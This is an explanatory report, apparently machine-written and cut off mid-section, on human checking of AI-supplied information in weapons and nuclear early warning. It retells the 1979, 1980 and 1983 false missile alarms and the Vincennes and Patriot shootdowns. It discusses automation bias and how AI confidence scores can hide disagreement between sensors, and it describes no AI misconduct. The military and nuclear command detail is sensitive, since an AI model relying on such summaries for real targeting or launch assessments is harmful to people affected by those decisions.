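# Human Checking of AI-Supplied Information in Semi-Autonomous Weapons and the Risk of Unintended Nuclear Escalation

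## What it means to check a machine's report, and where nuclear decisions depend on it

Armed forces use software to watch for attacks, pick out possible targets in sensor data and rank them. In most cases a person still decides whether to use force, but that person may be hundreds of kilometres away and may know nothing about the situation beyond what appears on a screen. If that information is wrong, the decision will probably be wrong too, unless the person notices in time. The stakes are highest for the nine states with nuclear weapons (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), because a wrong decision in or near their forces could start a nuclear war that no government wanted.

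The problem predates artificial intelligence, since missile-warning officers and air-defence crews acted on computer output during the Cold War. With AI, machines supply more conclusions to more people, faster, and it is often harder to work out how the machine reached each one.

### Weapons that wait for approval

No international forum has an agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so discussion often starts from the definitions in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can select targets itself and engage them with no further action by an operator.

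A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, choose when to fire, and guide itself to them in its final approach. The operator must still choose the target. The operator may choose a group, but it must be a specific one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft rather than any aircraft of a given model.

Selecting a target can demand little of the operator. The glossary defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". A machine may therefore identify the potential targets, leaving the person only to decide which one to engage. Suppose a drone films a road, and software labels one vehicle a mobile missile launcher and puts it at the top of a list. An operator sees a small blurred image, a label and a set of coordinates, finds nothing obviously wrong,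 and presses "approve". By the department's definition, a human being has selected the target. But the vehicle's type, position and importance all came from software, and if the vehicle was actually a water tanker, the approval did nothing to reveal the mistake.

A decision-support system is software that gives people information, classifications or recommendations, which they may accept or reject, but does not fire weapons itself. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes most current military uses of AI as decision support. The Department of Defense directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that produces a list of targets appears to fall outside it, even when weapons then strike everything on the list. The software in the launcher example could belong to either category, depending on whether it is part of the weapon or runs in a headquarters.

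Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande think this is a mistake. Their 2026 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets can "select and engage" in the directive's sense, and that the department should treat it as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* makes the milder criticism that the definitions don't make clear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders belongs, although the 2026 war in Iran showed AI already automating or advising on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon. However the software is classified, a semi-autonomous missile can work perfectly and still destroy the wrong building if the target list is wrong.

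The wording may change. It dates from January 2023, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update, with annual reviews after that.

Commentators usually say a weapon has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve an action before it happens. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 reissue, pointed out that the phrase never appeared in the Department of Defense's policy. The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. The phrase "human in the loop" is misleading because it describes when the person acts but not what the person knows. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that it creates a false sense of security. In 2003, the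 American Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft with human operators in the loop.

### Challenge and verification

Challenging a machine's output means questioning it before acting on it, while verifying it means testing it against evidence that is independent of that machine and its data. People can do either one without the other. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov challenged a missile warning in 1983 by reasoning that five missiles seemed too few for a real American attack. A crew that always waits for a second sensor verifies the output whether or not anyone doubts it.

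Missile-warning organisations call their version of that routine dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, and a ground radar detects radio waves bouncing off the missile. Sunlight on clouds may cause the satellite to give a false warning, but it won't affect the radar.

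The "same data" part of the definition is easy to overlook. In the water tanker example, an analyst might open the classifier's file and agree that it shows a launcher, a commander might read the analyst's summary, and a chatbot might draft a briefing from that summary. The classifier, the analyst, the commander and the briefing would then all agree, but the vehicle would have been observed only once. Running the classifier again on the same image would add no evidence. New evidence could come from a ground observer, a radar image from another aircraft, or a call to whoever runs the local water supply.

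More checking is not always better. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers. During a catapult launch, the flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft. The Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the stick because the computer is more reliable at this than even an elite pilot, and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

A warning officer should not trust a missile warning the way a pilot trusts the catapult computer, mainly because the warning system has no comparable track record. Carrier crews have launched aircraft an enormous number of times, in conditions that engineers understand well, and they know how often the computer gets it wrong. Nuclear crises are rare and differ from one another. Messmer points out that they provide little data for training an AI system, so a system trained on other kinds of crisis may miss or misread the signals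 in a nuclear one. The lack of data also means that nobody can measure the system's error rate in the conditions where it would matter most.

### Unable to check, and unwilling to

People stop checking for two quite different reasons. They may lose the ability to check, or they may lose the willingness.

Time is the most obvious limit on a person's ability to check a machine's report. Messmer describes the key risk of neural networks in this setting as a wrong output that human operators have neither the time nor the information to challenge. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan can have even less time to decide, because missiles between them have a short flight.

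The lack of information has several causes. One is opacity. A rule-based program follows fixed if-then steps, so it gives the same answer each time and an engineer can trace which rule produced it. A neural network recognises patterns it has learned from data, and even its designers may struggle to explain a particular output. An officer who asks why the system has reported an attack may get a confidence score, which does not explain the conclusion. Another cause is the lack of an independent source. If only one satellite covers the area, or only one database records what a building is for, the officer has nothing to check the output against, however much time is available. A person may also have a second source but no longer know how to read it. For example, someone who has supervised an automatic tracker for years has had little practice in tracking by hand. SIPRI, a peace research institute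 in Stockholm, lists this "deskilling" among the limitations of military AI in a June 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer.

Operators also become less willing to check a system's output for other reasons. They come to trust a system that has been right every day for two years, and because most of that trust is deserved, it is hard to suspend on the day the system is wrong. Procedure can discourage checking even when operators don't trust the system. If the checklist requires an operator to pass a warning on within a minute, an operator who stops to investigate is breaking a rule. Operators may also defer to the institution behind the output, since a junior officer who doubts a target list is also doubting the headquarters that sent it.

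Fear of blame can also discourage operators from overruling a machine. An operator who wrongly overrules it bears the responsibility alone, while one who follows it into an error shares the responsibility with its designers and everyone who ordered its use. Even being right may not protect an operator much, since Petrov's superiors officially reprimanded him for departing from protocol. A person who privately doubts an output may therefore have good career reasons to approve it.

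The distinction between being unable to check an output and being disinclined to check it matters because the remedies differ. Training in healthy scepticism does not help someone who has only forty seconds and one sensor, and someone with no wish to check will not use ten extra minutes. Each problem can also cause the other, since people who can never test an output tend to stop questioning it, and people who never question it lose the skill to test it. The two can be very hard to tell apart from outside because the log records an approval in either case.

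Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn describes it as over-relying on a system "even in the face of contradictory evidence". It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, like a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, like a writer who sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker underlined nothing. Military discussion tends to focus on errors of commission, such as acting on a false target or a false missile warning. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no alert to check.

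The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output when it should be accepted. A person whose weather app once wrongly forecast sun may ignore it for the rest of the summer and get soaked, although the app is right far more often than a glance out of the window. Similarly, an air defence crew may dismiss a true warning after a week of false ones.

Both definitions depend on how accurate the machine is, which limits what anyone can conclude from a single disaster. An operator who accepts a wrong output from a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 may have shown no bias at all. An operator who distrusted the output, but had no means of testing it and was under orders to act, has not shown bias either. Automation bias is a fault in how a person weighs evidence, so it covers some of the lost willingness but very little of the lost ability.

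### Escalation that nobody sought

Escalation is a rise in the level of a conflict, and SIPRI uses "nuclear escalation" for a rise that ends in the use of nuclear weapons. Writers on the subject usually distinguish deliberate escalation from two kinds that leaders don't intend, accidental and inadvertent. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) define both in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. In accidental escalation, a state commits the escalatory act *unintentionally*, through a technical malfunction, human error or loose control over its forces. For example, a missile might launch when nobody meant to fire it. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but escalates *unknowingly*, because it has crossed a line that matters to the other side. For example, it might bomb a radar station without realising that the enemy relies on that radar to detect nuclear attack.

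A leader who launches missiles because a screen shows incoming missiles that do not exist fits neither description well. Nothing has misfired, and the leader knows that launching is escalatory. The order is deliberate but rests on a false belief. SIPRI's broader wording, in which accidental escalation can result from "mistaken" actions, might cover the case, but grouping it with misfires hides a difference in how the two can be prevented. Locks, codes and rules requiring two people to act together guard against unauthorised launches. They do not protect against a properly authorised order from a misinformed leader, and may even help to carry it out. Preventing such an order depends on the quality of the information and on whether somebody tests it.

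All of these are unintended escalation in the broad sense, meaning an increase in conflict that the leaders involved did not seek. The cause can be a malfunction, false information, or an act whose effect on the other side those leaders misjudged.

### Two routes to nuclear use

One route is through early-warning systems, which use satellites, radars and computers to detect and assess possible missile launches. A sensor detects something, software classifies it as a launch, and warning officers assess the classification and pass it up to a leader, who decides whether to respond before the missiles land. Each step after the first depends on the one before. The pressure to decide early comes from fear of losing second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Leaders can wait to see whether anything explodes if they are confident that enough submarines or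 mobile missiles will survive. Without that confidence, they may believe that waiting would leave them unable to respond.

Horowitz and colleagues conclude from this that the states most worried about losing their second-strike capability have the strongest motive to accept risky automation, since it could give them faster detection and a surer response. Those states are also the least able to wait out a false alarm.

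There is still a good case for AI in early warning. Messmer argues that a system which recognises patterns faster than people can would give leaders more time to decide, and Horowitz and colleagues expect well-designed automation to improve reliability and reduce accidents. The danger is a false positive, a report of an attack that isn't happening. Whether faster detection helps on balance depends a lot on how people use the extra time. If they use it to verify the warning, the risk should fall. But if commanders come to expect faster decisions because the warning arrives faster, the extra time is lost, and the system may be harder to question than the one it replaced.

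The other route to nuclear use begins with a conventional clash or strike that affects a nuclear-armed state or its nuclear forces, and it requires no fault in any nuclear system. It is possible because conventional and nuclear forces often share launchers, command posts and support systems, a condition known as entanglement. SIPRI gives several examples. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and it assigns nuclear-capable stealth bombers to conventional strikes on ships. Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range missiles that may carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A cyberattack on a satellite that serves both purposes could lead the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

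On this route the machine's report may be false, as with the water tanker, or it may be true but dangerously incomplete. Software that labels an Iskander "missile launcher" is correct, but the label doesn't show whether a nuclear warhead is nearby or what the launcher's owner would conclude from losing it. An operator who carefully checks the label against an independent image will confirm it but learn neither of these things, because the check only covers whether the object is a missile launcher.

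The response to such a strike depends on the state that suffers it. China has declared that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States keep open the option of using them first against a broad range of threats. An attack on a state without nuclear weapons may also draw in a nuclear-armed ally. The victim will also rely on sensors, software and hurried officers to work out what hit it, so a second unchecked report can compound the effects of the first.

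The conventional route is longer and has more points at which somebody could stop. The historical record gives some reason for calm about both routes. Horowitz and colleagues (2019) knew of no accidental war, and found that accidents had raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. But that record comes mostly from a period when machines supplied less targeting information. It also reflects people catching errors, so it cannot show what would happen if they caught fewer.

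### AI in nuclear command and control in 2026

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues report that many countries had already automated parts of early warning, command and missile targeting, using rule-based programs of a kind in service for decades. They doubted that cautious bureaucracies would add machine learning quickly.

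For the United States, that forecast seems to have held so far. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. Some work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and it used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Scharre and Depp are well placed to judge, but they were not giving a full list of programmes, and classified ones could look different. If they are right, AI is spreading fastest on the conventional route.

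Oversight of the Pentagon's AI projects is patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of ten officials building ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is arguably a good sign because it shows they had looked for them. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, a military can't learn how often a fielded system is wrong, and operators can't know how much to trust it.

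Much less is public about the other nuclear-armed states. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons; China joined the United States in saying so in November 2024. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Outsiders know very little about which states use machine learning to filter warning data, how often their systems raise false alarms, or whether a duty officer can see the raw sensor readings behind an alert. The public promises don't answer these questions because they cover only who makes the decision. A government could keep its promise even if its leader based the decision on a warning that nobody had the time or inclination to test.

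## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, warning computers reported missile attacks that weren't happening. Each time, people doubted the report before anyone did anything irreversible. Their reasons were quite different each time, and some would have been useless in one of the other alarms.

### What radar could confirm, and when

Two US senators investigated the American warning system after the June 1980 alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) calls dual phenomenology a "fundamental and critical design feature". Under this design, satellites would report a launch shortly after it happened, and ground radars would confirm it later.

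Radars detected missiles later than satellites did because a missile first has to climb above the radar's horizon. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives 25 to 30 minutes of warning for the satellites and about 15 for the radars that watched for Soviet land-based missiles, which took about 30 minutes to arrive. For roughly the first ten or fifteen minutes, therefore, radar could not confirm a satellite warning or rule it out, since the screen would have been blank even in a real attack. Once the radars should have detected the missiles, a blank screen was very good evidence of a false alarm. Radars could detect missiles from submarines near the coast within minutes, but those missiles also took less time to land.

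Some false warnings came from radar. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon brought Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, into an emergency conference call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) adds that the experience made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

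Satellites produced doubtful reports more regularly. The system compared each heat source with recorded Soviet launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. A less sensitive system would have produced fewer doubtful reports but been more likely to miss a real launch. Over 1979 and the first half of 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences among duty officers and another 147, about two a week, on possible threats to North America.

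The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, judged whether these reports indicated a threat. If he thought one was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The senators listed four such conferences. The final step, a "missile attack conference", would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

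### An exercise on the live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. A later release by the National Security Archive puts the apparent attack at 1,400 missiles. The warning came from software that simulated a Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers. The simulation somehow got into the live warning display.

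Newspapers blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the exact failure, and he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

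In one respect the 1979 alarm was the hardest of the three to recognise as false, because somebody had written the data to look like a Soviet attack. Evidence from outside the contaminated computer exposed the error, which counting the missiles would not have done. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the warning centre was in contact with the radar sites, where operators saw no missiles. If the display showed missiles that had only just taken off, blank radars alone could not have proved the alarm false, so the lack of any satellite detection was presumably just as important.

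The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD assessed that no strategic attack was under way. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the outset. This may well be true, but they had a reason to say it, because Hart wanted to know why nobody had informed the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists also attributes some of the early scepticism to fairly low tension with Moscow, which nobody can count on in a crisis.

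The US military began taking precautions before it had finished checking the warning. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains strapping themselves into their combat chairs. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

After the American press reported the false alert, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter on 14 November that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that top American leaders had known nothing about it. The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting. He wrote privately that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed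 him.

The fix was straightforward. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. Afterwards it got a $16 million off-site test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

### The 46-cent chip, June 1980

The next serious alarm came before the test facility was finished, though the facility would not have prevented it. At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count quickly reached 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, where the screens showed no missiles.

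Within two minutes of the first display, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, explains that SAC did this even with data it knew to be ambiguous, so that the bombers could escape if the attack was real. After six minutes, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles supposedly seen by the northern radars. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles, all supposedly landed already.

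Officers at the command posts disbelieved the warnings within minutes for three reasons, according to Hart and Goldwater. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks when they should all have been receiving the same data.

Officers could check the sensors only because the satellites and the main coastal radars sent their data straight to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD. This let them compare a direct report with NORAD's processed one. The northern radars reported to NORAD alone, so when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles as detected by those radars, nobody at SAC could look at the radar data. Staff there had to ask NORAD or notice that the satellites had detected no launches.

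The fault was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's results. To keep its lines open, NORAD continuously transmitted the same kind of message it would use in an attack, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their information by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending to everyone else.

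Ending the alert took 33 minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference was also the signal for Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours.

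NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June false missiles appeared again, although the computer program now included a modification meant to catch a recurrence. SAC's crews started their engines again. This time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officials kept the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference.

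A famous story from this period is hard to date. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates wrote that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, as does the figure of 2,200, which contains only 2s and zeros, and in the later Archive release Odom describes the June conference call as "eerie". But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which caused the November alarm. He was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and his account may combine the two alarms.

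After June, NORAD replaced the zero-filled attack messages with ordinary test messages and installed a display showing what it was sending to the other command posts. The instructions for SAC's duty officer also changed. He had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, however sceptical he was. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. This check would slightly delay the bombers' start if the attack was real.

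Reviewers disagreed about how dangerous these incidents had been. Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war, because people had judged the false data correctly and an attack would have required many more decisions after starting engines. The GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same alarms could have had worse results during a period of serious tension, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. Sagan's argument seems right, because the order to start engines was sensible only if Soviet officers did not mistake it for preparation to attack. When journalists asked about that risk, an American official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

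The senators also worried that the controllers might not have recognised a real attack that began while they were looking for the source of the stray data. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. In July he reported that the suspect chip had not failed again under tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark in the margin.

### Petrov's five missiles, 26 September 1983

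Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that processed data from Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting American launches. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells the night from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The system rated the report as highly reliable. It then reported more launches, five in all, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

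Petrov told Hoffman that his team spent 15 seconds in shock. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he judged the report false less than five minutes after the alert began, largely on a guess. By then the alert had gone automatically to the general staff, so he could only telephone his superiors and say that he did not believe it.

Petrov had been trained to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made little sense to him. This was a good argument against a deliberate attack, since five missiles would have left most Soviet forces intact to retaliate, but a poor one against an accident, because five missiles launched by an American malfunction would have looked the same on his screen. It also would not have exposed the false warning of November 1979, when American screens showed 1,400 missiles.

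His distrust of Oko was better founded. The system was new and he knew it had flaws, so he had reason to give its "high reliability" rating less weight, but he could not tell from this whether this particular report was wrong.

Petrov also had no confirmation from telescopes or radar, but this was weaker evidence of a false alarm than retellings tend to suggest. If Soviet radars faced roughly the same geometry as American ones, missiles from the American interior would still have been below their horizon when he made his decision, so he should have expected no radar detections whether or not the attack was real. The absence of detections became stronger evidence with every minute, and according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, there was still no sign of a launch minutes later. Petrov therefore challenged the warning before it was verified, for sensible but inconclusive reasons.

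The false alarm occurred because a satellite registered sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds as a launch and the program that should have filtered out the reflection failed, as RFE/RL also reports. Investigators found further bugs in the system. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, but later reprimanded him over his paperwork and moved him to another post. He said the affair had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. Much less is public about the Soviet repairs than about the American ones.

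### Did Petrov prevent a war?

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) credits Petrov's quick thinking with averting nuclear war, as many accounts do. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who studies Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button". Petrov monitored data several levels below anyone who could order a launch. Above him were the command centres of the air defence forces, then the general staff, then the political leadership. False alarms were fairly common, and there were procedures for checking alarms. Even if the leadership had believed this one, Podvig says, its first step would have been a preliminary command, which would only have made it possible to transmit a launch order. The leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving that order.

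Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, was more pessimistic. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that Soviet leaders, if told that an attack had been launched and given a couple of minutes to decide, "would make a decision to retaliate".

The disagreement is partly about what those leaders would have heard. Blair's account begins with leaders being told that an attack is under way. Podvig doubts that such a message would have reached them through the levels of command in between, and doubts that they would have launched in response anyway. Podvig's account is more detailed, and it fits what is known of Perimeter, a Soviet system built in the 1980s. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes Perimeter as a system that would pass launch authority to a junior officer if sensors detected a nuclear attack and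 headquarters stayed silent. Leaders who were assured of retaliation could wait before launching. But Perimeter may not have been working in September 1983, and leaders might not have followed procedure three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

The claim that Petrov alone prevented a war is therefore probably false, but his judgment still mattered. Until any missiles came within radar range, everyone above him depended on the same satellite data. If he had endorsed the alarm, his superiors would have seen an experienced officer apparently confirming the computer's warning, though both relied on that data. By disagreeing, he gave them a reason to wait for the radar data.

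### What an AI confidence score might have changed

An AI system that took in all the satellite and radar data could have shown the duty officer a single figure for the likelihood of an attack. Petrov and the officers who received the Oregon radar's report in October 1979 already had a rating much like this. Both ratings were high and wrong, but each relied on one kind of sensor, and a system that combined several might well do better.

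Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the hopes for such systems. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in 2026 to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, and spot odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. American satellites were already doing a version of the signature comparison in 1980, but a modern system could presumably do it much better.

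The 1983 alarm is the strongest case for data fusion. A program that combined the warning satellite's data with the position of the sun, the cloud cover and a second satellite's view from another angle might have rejected the five reported launches before any siren sounded. That would have been safer than relying on a sceptical officer happening to be on shift.

A fusion program at NORAD would not have prevented the June 1980 error, because NORAD's analysis was correct and the chip corrupted the message on its way out. The error could have been harder to catch if the message had carried only a percentage score. The chip might have turned 00 into 22 at SAC and 20 at the Pentagon, and neither figure is as obviously wrong as 220 missiles landing unnoticed. A program at each command post that compared NORAD's message with the direct sensor data would have caught the fault, but a simple rule could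 have done the same without AI.

For the November 1979 warning, the fusion program's score would have depended on where the exercise data entered the system. If simulated satellite and radar reports had entered ahead of the program, they would have agreed closely, and the program would have returned a very high score. Only someone who checked the real sensors, or telephoned the people running them, would have known that the warning was false.

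An officer who sees only a single score also cannot tell what produced it. A score of 60 per cent could mean that a satellite has detected a launch but the missiles are not yet within radar range, in which case the officer should wait for the radar data. It could also mean that the radars should be detecting missiles by now and aren't, in which case the satellite is probably wrong. American officers became suspicious in June 1980 because their sources disagreed, and a program that averages the sources into one score hides that disagreement.

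Designers can make a display show the score together with what each sensor reports and whether each one is able to report anything yet. Depp and Scharre ask whether operators should see the raw data as well as the algorithm's conclusion, and they point out that wording matters too. A system that has detected fuel going into a missile could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Preparing to launch" is already a conclusion, whereas "fueling" describes what the system detected and leaves room for an analyst to look further.

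American duty officers in 1979 and 1980 assessed about two possible threats a week. If software filtered out nearly all of these, the officers would have fewer nuisance alarms to wear them down, but also far less practice at telling a false alarm from a real one. Depp and Scharre doubt that anyone can watch a machine for hours and then suddenly step in correctly when it fails.

Another idea is a "dual algorithm" rule modelled on dual phenomenology, with two AI systems trained on different data and using different methods. This could catch a mistake made by only one of them, but it would not replace a second sensor. In 1983, two algorithms analysing data from the same satellite would both have received the misleading signal caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

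## Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003: two air-defence systems, opposite mistakes

None of the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 led anyone to fire a weapon. Air-defence crews are in a more dangerous position, because they have the authority to shoot and sometimes only a minute to decide. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with some 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system was correctly recording the aircraft's altitude and transponder code, but the crew believed otherwise. US Army Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when they accepted their system's false reports of attacking missiles and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

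### From radar contact to missile launch

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers, screens and missiles. When the radar detects an aircraft, the computer gives it a track number and keeps updating its position, course, speed and altitude. The ship can also send the aircraft a radio signal through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code in one of several "modes". In 1988 a Mode II reply indicated a military aircraft, but both civil and military aircraft could send Mode III replies.

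Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and the radar operators on Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". His comments appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which consists of an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and responses from Crowe and General George Crist, the regional commander.

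Launching a missile from Vincennes took several human actions. The anti-air warfare coordinator ordered the engagement, the missile system supervisor pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned a key. The ship also had two rapid-fire guns for close defence that could work automatically. On the day of the shootdown, one was broken and the other was in automatic mode but set to hold fire.

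Patriot, a land-based system, leaves less of the classification to people. Its computer labels an object, for example as a particular kind of missile, based on how the object flies and whether it answers IFF. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

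John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-total automation was reasonable for Safeguard, since anyone using it would already be in a nuclear war and willing to accept very high risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of other aircraft, where it is much more likely to mislabel what it tracks. In automatic mode, its operators also have few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

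When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, though Hawley heard of several close calls. In his view, the Army came home overconfident. In 1992 he urged the people who developed the system and its training to be careful with automatic mode, but "got nowhere".

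### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and Iran's air force.

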